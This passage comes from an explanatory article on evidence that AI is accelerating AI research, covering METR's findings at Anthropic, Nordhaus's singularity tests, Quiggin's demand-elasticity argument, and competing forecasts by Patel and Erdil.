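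METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic, but this is only a partial answer because companies also use compute for experiments. OpenAI says its supply of compute grew considerably while its researchers were running more experiments. Isolating the effect of AI would require knowing what the same researchers could have achieved with the same chips and money but without AI help, and no public data come close to showing that.

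Unreleased models strengthen the case for continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the company's internal models rule that out. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but it is in the direction a feedback loop would produce.

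Cotra has a better argument. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a one-time increase in researchers' speed would produce a burst of progress that gradually faded. AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old rate for another year or two without faster growth in computing, that would suggest that better models are continuing to speed up research. It wouldn't show that the effect is strong enough to make progress accelerate further. It was not yet that strong, according to Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate.

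METR found no obvious obstacles that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic removed the details of this analysis too. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI makes research faster, but only early and indirect evidence that this speedup is causing further speedups.

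### Software that people release and use

Ordinary software companies adopted the same coding tools, so their experience provides some evidence of how much of a gain in coding carries through to finished software. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

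Some of the difference probably comes from work that AI did not speed up as much, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and coordinating with other people. AI laboratories face the same problems, and they also have to wait for training runs. But a laboratory doesn't need customers to download its experiments, and a faster internal tool can help its researchers the same day. The study is a good reason not to treat code as a measure of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about the speed of AI research.

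### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI were about to cause explosive economic growth, we would expect to see signs of it in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what those signs should be. His argument depends on how easily computers and software can replace other things.

On the production side, the effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily machines can replace workers. If firms can easily use computing instead of labour, they buy more of it, and a growing share of the economy's income goes to the owners of machines. More and more of the economy can then grow at the speed of machine production, so growth accelerates. If firms mostly need machines and workers together, labour becomes the scarce input, its share of income rises, and the slow growth of the workforce holds the economy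 back.

Several economic trends can be used to test whether a singularity is approaching. Most importantly, productivity growth should accelerate. Capital (machines, buildings and software) should also receive a rising share of income, and the economy should use more capital for each dollar of output. Computers and software should make up a growing part of that capital, and capital goods should get cheaper at an increasing rate.

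Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to consumers. If people spend a larger share of their income on digital products as these get cheaper, the fastest-improving industries become a larger part of the economy and raise its average growth rate. If people spend the savings on restaurants, housing and health care instead, industries that improve more slowly come to make up most of the economy.

He found some of the expected signs, including increases in capital's share of income and in the share of capital made up of computers and software. But most of the tests pointed the other way, and productivity growth was not accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

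His data predate the spread of AI agents, so the tests need repeating. The boom in data centres would probably now raise both the amount of capital and computers' share of it. But companies invest before they know whether the machines will raise output, so those two tests could come out positive during a boom that later fails. Productivity growth is harder to raise by spending alone, but it would pick up only some time after AI research did.

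### Quiggin and the demand for computing

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin makes a closely related argument by asking how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra purchases offset the lower price, so total spending stays the same.

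Small differences from 1 have large effects when prices fall a long way. Suppose the price of computing halves ten times, making it about a thousand times cheaper.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | A quarter of the original |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 4 times the original |

If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy as it improves, but if it is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks even as it improves enormously. Quiggin thinks the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. That would help to explain how computers could improve so much without raising overall growth.

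Most of the post is a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that Quiggin first published in 2005. His copy took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book sent by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, even though he could by then download shelves of books in minutes. He argued that people who work with computers all day easily mistake rapid change in their own field for rapid change everywhere.

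In his November 2026 introduction, Quiggin describes two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely unchanged. The benefits would still be large, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost and the building boom would stop. He finds this second outcome "a bit more plausible" at present, but says no one can be sure.

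The argument usefully connects the research loop to the money that pays for it. If AI companies can't sell enough computing to cover the cost of new data centres, they will have fewer chips for experiments, however good their AI researchers are. But past demand may be a poor guide if AI becomes able to do whole jobs. Companies would then be buying a substitute for labour, and they spend far more on wages than on information technology. The elasticity could rise well above 1 with no earlier sign in the figures.

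### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

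Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two men disagree less about the next few years than those dates suggest. AI could match the best AI researchers without setting off an explosion, and full automation includes much work outside research.

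They seem to disagree most about whether mathematics is a good guide to other fields. A mathematician needs little equipment, and a computer can often check a proof in minutes. AI research has some of the same advantages, since a program can measure whether new code runs faster. But someone also has to choose which experiments are worth running and find the chips to run them on. Patel's forecast holds only if AI acquires that judgement soon or progress depends on it less than people think. Anthropic argues the latter, saying that most advances in AI come from trying many small improvements and fixing what breaks.

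In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that research depends on computing power and experiments as well as researchers' effort, so automating that effort alone would speed up research less than many people expect. A median of 2040 also leaves time for AI to learn jobs that provide less training data or require physical skill. If Erdil is right about computing, the faster pace at Anthropic should fade unless its supply of chips grows faster too. Patel's forecast leaves much less room for such a slowdown, so the next two years of research at the leading laboratories should provide better evidence than the past year has for judging which of them is right.
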